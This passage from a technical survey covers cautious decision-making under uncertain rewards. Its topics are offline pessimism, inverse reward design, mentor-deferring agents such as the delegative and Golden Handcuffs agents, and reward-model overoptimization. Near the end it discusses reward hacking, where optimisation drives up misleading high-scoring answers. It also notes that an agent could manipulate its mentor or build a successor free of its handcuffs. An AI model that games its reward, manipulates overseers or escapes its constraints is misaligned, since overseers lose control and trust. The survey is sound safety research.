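where k is the number of actions and δ is a small number set by k and the smallest n. No rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With ten actions and at least 10,000 observations of each, the result covers values of α from about −3 to 3 and limits the loss to 0.25.

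The guarantees are alike because the worst case is hard for every rule. With any record, the best action could be among those with the fewest observations, and then no calculation can reliably find it. Jin and colleagues' optimality result is consistent with this because its standard varies with how well the record covers the best policy in each case, rather than being the same for all cases.

The rules differ greatly on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues describe two groups of actions, one good and one bad, with a record that covers only some of them well. For example, suppose two ways of handling mail are worth 0.8 and two are worth 0.3. The record has 400 ratings of each option in one group and one rating of each in the other, with the same random error as before. The table shows the bounds at two standard errors when the observed averages equal the true ones.

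| Well-recorded group | Lower bounds (good, bad) | Pessimism takes | Upper bounds (good, bad) | Optimism takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good options | 0.77, −0.30 | good | 0.83, 0.90 | bad |
| Bad options | 0.20, 0.27 | bad | 1.40, 0.33 | good |

Both rules let the amount of data on an option outweigh its average rating. The greedy rule chooses well in both rows if the single ratings are accurate. In the first row, though, there is a 9% chance that a lucky rating makes a bad option look best. With fifty poorly recorded bad options instead of two, that chance rises to 91%.

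Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which its loss is arbitrarily many times that of another rule with a good worst-case guarantee. The theorem is about ratios, and the losses themselves can be negligible. In the pair of problems used for the proof, two options with 100 observations each would differ by 1, and a greedy rule would choose the wrong one less than once in a trillion times. A rule that favoured the right option in advance would err even less often. So the theorem doesn't show that the choice between rules matters much on those problems.

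### When pessimism is the better choice

Xiao and colleagues also offer a qualified defence of pessimism. It does well if the record covers at least one good action thoroughly, whereas optimism needs thorough coverage of every action worse than some good one. The condition for pessimism is usually easier to meet. If m of the k actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each, pessimism has the smaller upper bound on its loss with probability at least

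1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

This is one half for two actions and 99.6% for ten actions with five well covered.

An upper bound can be far above the actual loss, so Xiao and colleagues checked the pattern in simulations. With two actions, pessimism and optimism each did best on half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which pessimism beat both other rules approached 100%. They also built problems with 100 actions, some to favour pessimism and others to favour optimism. Pessimism did best when 30% of the data concerned the best action or the tenth best, and optimism did best when the record contained very few observations of the good actions.

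For systems that serve people, how well pessimism works therefore depends on how the record was produced. A log of what people chose for themselves probably includes something they like, but a log from a service that has only offered mediocre options does not, and pessimism would leave that service unchanged.

Their other argument for pessimism compares the loss on each problem with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. They measure this difficulty by the expected error of a statistician who is told which action is best and has to estimate its value. Xiao and colleagues prove that the loss from pessimism is never more than this error times a factor that grows very slowly with the amount of data. The greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit. By this standard pessimism is nearly optimal, but it allows large losses in the cases where pessimism does badly. If a person would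 love something that hardly appears in the record, its value is hard to estimate, so the standard allows a large loss.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) shows that optimism achieves the best possible worst-case regret when some interaction follows the record. When few rounds remain, the action with the fewest recorded observations still limits what any method can guarantee. A pessimistic system may never try that action, however many rounds it has, if the action is the best one and the others have perfectly predictable rewards.

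### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

A record can also consist of a single item, the reward function that a designer wrote down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat this function as evidence about the true reward instead of as its definition. They assume that a designer tends to write a proxy reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. In symbols,

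P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training by following the proxy),

where β measures how skilful the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards.

Their test is a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target and stay off the grass, and considers only maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The maps used for testing also contain 5% lava, which the designer forgot. A robot that takes the proxy reward literally may drive across the lava. No training map had lava, so every possible reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps. The proxy therefore gives no evidence about which reward for lava is right, and the posterior for it is as wide as the prior.

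Knowing this is not enough to avoid the lava. If the possible rewards for a lava cell are −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, a greedy planner treats lava as harmless because the average is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of reward functions from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst case across the set. With this method, the robot mostly avoided the lava. It also did better in a version where two sensors agree on every training map but disagree about lava, with one giving the same reading as for the target and the other the same reading as for grass. The robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

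In the hardest version, the robot had no direct indicator of terrain, only 50 noisy measurements per cell. Inverse reward design still worked well when the designer's reward was a linear function of those measurements. Both it and the literal robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the labels are not a linear function of the measurements, which made it harder to infer what the designer might have meant and how uncertain to be about it.

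Two choices in the planner had large effects. The first was whether to take the worst case separately at each step or once for the whole path. Taking it at each step was safer because, with a limited number of draws, a single reward function rarely captures the worst case for every type of terrain. The second was the reference point, which the planner needs for the same reason as Zhu and colleagues' method. A very uncertain robot stays where it is if the reference is its starting position, but if the reference is the mix of terrain it would have crossed in training, it tries to reproduce that mix. Using the training mix worked best in Lavaland, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps.

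The main limitation is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including, in their example, "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. The posterior must also include a reward function close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no linear function of those values would describe what the designer wants.

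### Trading average reward against the tail

A planner that always considers the worst hypothesis can give up a great deal to avoid a remote danger. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise. Their method chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward over the worst hypotheses).

The second term is CVaR applied to the posterior over reward functions, so it guards against misunderstanding the person. At λ = 1 the method is greedy, and at λ = 0 it uses only the tail.

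Suppose a summary has a 1% chance of being worth −10 to the person and is otherwise worth 0.9. Its expected value is 0.79, and its average over the worst tenth of outcomes is −0.19. The familiar way is worth 0.6 for certain, so the assistant sends the summary only if λ is above about 0.8. The designer has to choose λ because it expresses how much risk is acceptable, which data on the person's mail can't determine.

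Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory that must decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very costly, especially with old machines. The greedy policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, the policy always replaces the parts of the oldest machines and randomly chooses whether to replace those of middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduced the worst losses and only slightly reduced expected reward.

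The random choice serves a different purpose here than in posterior sampling. If one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, and the system doesn't know which, always choosing the same one risks getting 0 every time. Choosing by coin flip guarantees an average of one half, whichever option is better. This hedges the total over many decisions, but doesn't protect a person who faces the choice only once.

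In another test, a robot saw one demonstration of a path that crossed white cells and avoided red ones, then had to start from a place the demonstration had not covered. The greedy policy took a short cut through the red cells. Two other versions used the same posterior and were both maximally cautious (λ = 0), but they behaved differently because they measured reward from different reference points. The version that measured reward relative to the demonstrator avoided red completely. The version that measured absolute reward still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward and a longer path crosses more of them.

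Both versions outperformed an older worst-case method and an older risk-neutral one. But Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior that their own method had used for planning, so the comparison confirms that the method achieves its stated objective without testing whether the posterior was accurate. They say the method does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) later extended the same objective to continuous movements and to environments whose workings the system doesn't know in advance. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025), a summary of this line of research, adds a step in which the system asks for more human input when uncertainty is too great for hedging, though this is possible only if the record isn't fixed.

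### What behaviour cannot reveal

All these methods start from a set of plausible reward functions, which a record of behaviour alone does not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

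Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. For any proposed reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, even if it is one that ignores rewards and always acts that way. Suppose a person files newsletters every morning. They might like tidy mail and act sensibly, hate tidy mail and consistently do the opposite of what would help, or not care and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching for longer can't separate them.

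A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. If a sensible account consists of a planner and a reward function, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner minimise it instead of maximising it, and the new account is almost exactly as simple. Other degenerate accounts, such as "the person values doing whatever the person does", are probably simpler than the sensible one, because they leave out the detail needed to describe real human biases.

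Pessimism therefore can't use the record to choose between actions. If every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is possible, one of them gives −1 to everything, so all actions have the same worst case. Measuring regret instead doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Measuring rewards relative to a reference option does produce a definite choice, but that choice doesn't depend on the record. For every hypothesis in which an action is better than the reference, the reversed hypothesis makes it worse by the same amount. The reference option therefore always has the best worst case, so the system picks whatever default its designer chose.

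To learn what people want from their behaviour, a designer needs assumptions about how people's actions relate to their interests. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they cannot be learned from observation. Each method above relies on one. Zhu and colleagues assume that people usually choose the better option, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that designers usually write rewards that work in training, and Brown and colleagues that demonstrators usually act well. Learning from answers to direct questions also requires such assumptions, because answering is a behaviour. People make them about each other and often agree on when somebody is acting irrationally, so reasonable ones may be available. But if the designer's assumption is wrong, even a wider confidence bound calculated under it may exclude what the person wants.

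## Proofs about mistakes that cannot be undone

The regret bounds for optimism and posterior sampling hold for systems that can recover from their mistakes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption. Their agent runs only once, in an environment that could follow any rule a computer can simulate. After each action it sees an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. They prove that if an agent is certain to become optimal in every such environment, and the real one does not offer near-perfect rewards forever, then with probability 1 the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

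Here, "optimal" means only that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard, because nothing it could do from there would be better. Low regret is harder to achieve, because regret compares the agent's reward with what was possible at the start.

### Why such an agent tries everything

The proof starts from any plan that the agent might stop trying. Consider an assistant that has never permanently deleted a whole mailbox. Its experience is consistent with an environment that matches the real one until the assistant deletes the mailbox, and then gives perfect rewards forever. A computer can simulate this environment if it can simulate the real one, so the agent must become optimal there too, which requires trying the plan. If the attempt brings no such reward, the same argument applies to one more attempt.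 The agent therefore carries out every computable plan infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If one of those plans destroys the agent 1% of the time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%, and further attempts push it towards zero. The agent can avoid this only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. The theorem applies to any event, including the loss of a person's mail.

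Posterior sampling falls under a slightly weaker version of the theorem. In this setting, the agent acts on each environment it draws for longer and longer intervals. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how well the best policy does. The agent also draws false hypotheses that predict something better, and discovers the error by testing them. Its shortfall, averaged over time, therefore goes to zero in every computable environment. The drawback is that any event either happens or stops being available on a steady share of steps.

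The theorem does not automatically cover optimistic agents, because they have a comparable guarantee only in a restricted class of environments. The proof still applies if that class includes the altered environments, in which one more attempt leads to perfect rewards, because an optimistic agent that considers these environments possible has to keep testing for them.

An agent that maximises expected reward over its whole future can stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single try at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If a try at step 100 also gives 0, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so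 the agent never tries it again. This caution depends on the prior, which could just as easily favour the trap.

### What a mentor adds

Without outside knowledge, no learning rule can reliably avoid traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Before its first choice, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so any rule will do badly in at least one of them.

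A mentor, which Kosoy calls an advisor, can supply the missing knowledge by choosing an action for the agent, which learns from the choice. Cohen and colleagues point out that the mentor need not be able to recognise dangerous plans. In a complex environment, a person may never cause an elaborate disaster by accident, even though they would not foresee it if an agent began to cause it.

Their own agent, Mentee, explores only by deferring to a mentor, and defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents that try everything.

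### Posterior sampling that hands over unsafe choices

In Kosoy's algorithm, each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best plan under it for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the mentor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the mentor choose and updates its beliefs based on what the mentor does. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

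In the inbox case, the assistant could permanently delete old newsletters or file them. Under one hypothesis, deleting is harmless and slightly better than filing, and the mentor does it 20% of the time. Under the other, some newsletters contain the only copies of the person's tickets, and the mentor never deletes newsletters. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, ordinary posterior sampling has a 50% chance of deleting newsletters on the first morning. Kosoy's version hands the decision to the mentor instead, because one remaining hypothesis rules out deletion.

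A single deletion by the mentor would show that deleting newsletters is harmless, and the assistant could then delete them alone. If the mentor instead files them 14 times in a row, the probability that deleting is harmless drops to 4%. This is below the assistant's threshold of 5%, so it discards that hypothesis and files newsletters from then on. If deleting is in fact harmless, there is a 4% chance that the mentor files 14 in a row and misleads the assistant, but the person loses only a little convenience.

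The guarantee requires a mentor who never enters a trap and who takes the best long-run action with at least some small probability. Let t be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The average loss per step shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), and the number of times the agent hands control to the mentor grows in proportion to t^(1/4). A horizon 16 times as long halves the loss per step and doubles the number of handovers. The agent approaches the best possible performance, even if the mentor usually chooses badly among the safe actions.

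The constants in these rates are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound on loss exceeds the largest possible loss until the horizon reaches about 28 million steps, even if the constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified is only 1. The proof also requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the parameters for a particular horizon. The reward depends on the visible state in the same way under every hypothesis, so the agent is uncertain about what its actions will cause but not about what is good.

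### When only the mentor sees the reward

Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the harder case, in which the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward, while the mentor knows both. The agent learns what is valuable only from the mentor's choices. It calculates each action's expected loss under its current beliefs and acts alone if any of these losses is below a threshold. Otherwise it lets the mentor act. This is closer to a greedy rule with a safety limit than to posterior sampling.

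The mentor's choices must be informative enough to reveal the reward. Kosoy assumes that the probability that the mentor takes an action falls exponentially with β times the share of all future value the action would destroy. The rationality parameter β plays a similar role to the reliability parameter in the Bradley-Terry model. It must grow faster than t^(2/3) as the horizon t increases, so the mentor becomes more careful when more is at stake.

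Kosoy illustrates the assumption with a trap, a harmless action that gives a reward of 0, and a good action that gives a reward of 1. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and β at its borderline value of 100, the mentor is about e^(−100) times as likely to enter the trap as to take the good action. But the mentor takes the good action only about 1.1 times as often as the harmless one, because wasting one step loses only a thousandth of the total value. Acting alone, the mentor would earn about half of the possible reward. The agent watches long enough to see which action the mentor prefers, and then takes it every time.

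The required watching grows in proportion to t^(2/3), which a comment on the essay explains as a balance between two losses. A higher threshold lets the agent act alone on worse guesses, while a lower one leaves more choices to an imperfect mentor. The total loss is smallest when the two losses are equal, which happens at about t^(2/3) hand-overs to the mentor.

When the agent can see the reward, a much weaker assumption about the mentor is enough. Kosoy (2017) explains in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that the mentor in the visible-reward version only has to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take a nearly optimal one. In the inverse version, the best action must also be the mentor's most likely choice, because a mentor who habitually took a safe but second-best action would teach the agent to do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind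 of normative assumption is unavoidable when a system infers preferences from behaviour.

Both versions allow for "corrupt" states, in which somebody has sabotaged the channel to the mentor or the agent has manipulated the mentor. The inverse version requires the mentor to avoid such states as strongly as if the agent would behave in the worst possible way afterwards. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strict, because by then the agent may already know enough to detect the corruption and continue without the mentor.

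### Taking the worst case over world models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses posterior sampling only to decide who acts. The agent selects models of the world in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, which here measures pessimism, not rationality. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. If three models have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, an agent with β = 0.95 considers the first two, and one with β = 0.99 considers all three.

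To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. For example, suppose the mentor's sampled value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3 and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 25%. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero. Deferring lets the agent keep learning about better options, unlike a pessimistic system with a fixed record, but it learns about them only from the mentor's choices.

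Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also proved a safety result they call "Probably Respecting Precedent", which concerns events that have never happened, such as deleting the whole mailbox. For any such event and every model of the world, the agent's model class contains a doomed version that makes the same predictions until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, no experience can count against the doomed version of the true model. As long as the agent considers this version, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

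The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of the doomed version of the true model. If w is one in a million, 99% confidence requires β = 0.99999999. A period in which the mentor takes every action could raise the effective value of w before the agent starts to act. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, but a computer must be able to recognise it within the limits on time and memory that define the model class.

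The theorem restricts who completes an unprecedented event, but the agent's earlier actions can still make the event inevitable. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever its β. An observer who tests whether the choices come from a fair coin will therefore eventually become 99% sure that they don't. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. A very pessimistic agent almost certainly won't make the final choice that convinces the observer, so the mentor usually makes it.

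### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use explicit models of the world. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one may observe that no accident happened but not how likely an accident was.

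Their assumption of "local generalization" lets the agent apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. If the mentor would take an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation adds at most L × (distance between the situations) to the risk. A later paper gives the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. The two usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a suitable measure of distance would have to place the two images far apart.

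Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent relies on similarity alone and asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1. Their proof divides the range of situations into many sections and makes the safe action in each section independent of the safe actions in the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. If L is 1, a wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But an agent that guesses wrongly in 45% of all rounds has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor avoids it for certain.

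The positive result therefore assumes a limit on how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be. The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn it if no mistake were catastrophic. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It then draws a policy according to these weights. The agent takes the action this policy recommends if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

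Random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check keeps each mistake small. As the number of rounds grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. Ordinary regret bounds guarantee only that the average loss per round goes to zero, which does not rule out near-certain catastrophe at some point.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to tasks in which actions change later situations and the agent must also earn reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path, so an agent that enters a trap is still measured against the mentor's path rather than the best it could do inside the trap. They prove that the agent's total regret is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem, where T is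 the number of steps. An agent with a 1% total risk of irreversibly leaving the mentor's path loses at most about 1% of the available reward as a result. The result applies even with infinitely many possible states.

The agent asks many more questions when situations have more relevant features. In the later paper, the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one feature, but about 530,000 with ten. An agent that asks for help on more than half of its decisions is hardly self-sufficient, although an initial set of recorded mentor decisions could reduce the number of questions.

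### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain pessimism from an ordinary expected-reward calculation. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new. At each step, it calculates the expected value of acting optimally under its beliefs. If this value is −1 or lower, it lets a mentor choose the action. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor.

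The agent also follows randomly chosen mentors for limited periods to learn from them. At step t, it starts such a period with probability t^(−1/3), and the periods slowly get longer.

The safety result again relies on possibilities that no experience can rule out. The prior covers all environments that a computer can simulate, including ones that behave normally until some new event occurs and then give −L forever. Simpler environments get higher prior probabilities. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event, then the agent will never cause that event before a mentor does, provided that

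L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a fixed but unspecified constant. Each additional bit in the description doubles the required L. If K + C is 30, L has to be about a billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen measure performance by comparing the agent at each step with the best of its mentors, excluding any it almost never samples. Over T steps, the sum of the squared shortfalls grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Cohen and Hutter proved only that their agent eventually catches up with one mentor, without showing how fast. Both comparisons start from whatever situation the agent is already in, so protection against traps has to come from the safety results.

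A larger L gives more safety but weakens the performance bound, which contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 999, this term exceeds the largest possible sum of squared shortfalls until about 2 × 10^20 steps. The agent also needs mentors for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would spend about 70% of its time following them around the millionth step, and about 4% around the trillionth.

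| Agent | When the mentor acts | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Price | Does the agent see the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's delegative agent | A remaining hypothesis says the mentor would never take the planned action | Near-optimal reward; about t^(1/4) hand-overs | Mentor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally; finitely many hypotheses and states | Large constants; horizon set in advance | Yes |
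| Inverse version | Every action has too high an expected loss | Near-optimal reward; about t^(2/3) hand-overs | Mentor knows the reward and the world, and prefers the best action | Very strong demands on the mentor | No, only the mentor does |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimist | A sampled mentor looks better than the agent's worst case, or that worst case is zero | Eventually at least mentor-level; probably never first to cause a given event | True world in the model class; mentor avoids the event | Intractable except with very simple models; no rate | Yes |
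| Plaut and colleagues' agent | The situation is unlike those where the mentor took the same action | Catastrophe risk approaches the mentor's; share of questions goes to zero | Known, learnable class of mentor policies; similar situations carry similar risks | Many questions when situations have many features | No |
| Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs | Expected value falls to −1, or at random for learning | Squared shortfalls against the best mentor grow as about T^(2/3); never first to cause a simple event | True world in the prior; mentors avoid the event | Uncomputable; blocks harmless novelty | Yes |

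### What the results imply about unknown preferences

Only two of these constructions work when the agent does not observe its reward. In the inverse version, the agent learns what the mentor values and can serve those values better than the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues' agent does not learn values, but its guarantee holds for every payoff function that meets the similarity assumption, so the designer does not need to know what people want. However, the agent only aims to match the mentor, and it will repeat the mentor's mistakes about what a person would like.

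The proofs for the other agents assume that the reward signal is correct, so ratings given out of politeness would mislead these agents just as they mislead a bandit algorithm. The safety results for Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent would still hold, because they do not depend on what the reward measures. An assistant of either type might send unwanted summaries for years if mentors had sent some before, but it would be very unlikely to wipe the mailbox before a mentor had ever done so. The results therefore protect against new kinds of harm even if the agent has not learned what people want, but they do not prevent slow, familiar harms.

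### Is a safe mentor a realistic assumption?

All of these agents depend on a mentor who avoids mistakes that cannot be undone. Kosoy acknowledged in 2017 that this assumption is unrealistic for people. It also rules out one of the main uses Kosoy had in mind, an AI system that prevents catastrophes, because the mentor would already have to be able to avoid any catastrophe without the system's help.

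Plaut and colleagues reply that their guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance is only slightly higher. They add that we may want to avoid applications with no reliably safe mentor. That is sensible advice for a hospital deciding whether to use an AI surgeon, but it restricts the results to tasks that people can already do safely.

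A mentor's knowledge of the world can also be incomplete. For the inverse version, Kosoy shows that if the mentor's beliefs are well calibrated, the agent does as well as possible, judged by those beliefs. No method could guarantee more in cases like Kosoy's two-action example, where nothing reveals the trap beforehand.

A harder problem is that the mentor takes over in situations the agent has created. Someone who would never lose an important message while sorting their own mail might lose one after an assistant has rearranged ten thousand. The coin example has the same structure. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study whether mentors can remain safe when they inherit the consequences of other policies' actions. They add that an agent could build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop this.

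### Broad hypotheses and limited computation

The proofs also require the truth to be among the possibilities the agent considers. The papers by Cohen and Hutter and by Ebtekar and Cohen meet this requirement by including almost every environment a computer could simulate, but no computer can carry out the resulting calculations exactly. Kosoy uses a finite list of hypotheses, which makes the calculations possible but the requirement much harder to satisfy. Plaut and colleagues need no posterior, but they assume a known class of mentor policies and a perfect measure of whether a situation is familiar. They compare this measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

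Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate their agent, since some research suggests that these networks are already biased towards simple explanations in a similar way. This hope is reasonable for predicting ordinary events, where a good approximation needs only the most probable models. It is less reasonable for safety, because the proofs rely on improbable models in which a new event leads to disaster. An approximation that dropped those models could predict everything correctly until such an event occurred.

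### The cost of avoiding anything new

Neither Cohen and Hutter's agent nor the Golden Handcuffs agent can tell a good new event from a bad one. If no mentor has sent this person a summary, an assistant with a large enough L will not send the first one, even if the person would love it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the same rule could prevent an agent from achieving more than its mentors can. Events that matter to nobody can also trigger the rule. Reaching the millionth step is unprecedented and easy to describe, so with a large L the agent would hand that step to a mentor even if nothing else had changed.

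The restriction allows the agent to do more than imitate its mentor. The agent in the coin example earns more than its mentor by repeating the better of two familiar actions, and an inbox assistant could combine familiar steps in a more useful order, as long as the result was not a simple new event. A designer can also add mentors who try more things. If any of them sent one summary, sending summaries would no longer be unprecedented. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors if formal verification can establish that they are safe. For a person's mail, that would mean checking which experiments the person could recover from, which cannot be proved from the software alone, without information about the person.

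## Language model experiments on pessimistic use of learned rewards

Most of the mentor-based agents are impossible to compute for anything as complex as a language model. Developers who want to be cautious in using a learned reward therefore use rougher methods, such as penalising departures from a reference model, combining several reward models, or lowering the scores of answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The guarantees for offline pessimism require valid error bounds, which nobody has for a large neural network, so the support for these methods comes mainly from experiments.

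### Measuring overoptimization

Collecting enough human judgements to measure overoptimization precisely is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They could then optimize a language model for high proxy scores and check the gold score at each stage.

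They did this in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the fitted curves are

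best-of-N: gain in gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and vanishes at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The usual formula for this divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. If the best result came at N = 20, the whole gain would be gone by about N = 10,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain vanishes at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

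Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies were more robust. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues' 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. It also cites later evidence of the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

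Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward never declines.

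The experiment treats the gold model as the truth, so it cannot detect a gap between the answers that annotators choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues describe as stabilising learning when the reward model is noisy or wrong. Its effect depends heavily on its weight, τ, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of a reference model's answers are plain and worth 0, 29.9% are helpful and worth 1, and 0.1% look impressive but mislead the reader, and are worth −3. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the misleading answers +3. The table shows the optimal policy for three values of τ.

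| Penalty weight τ | Share of misleading answers | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 91% | 2.81 | −2.63 |

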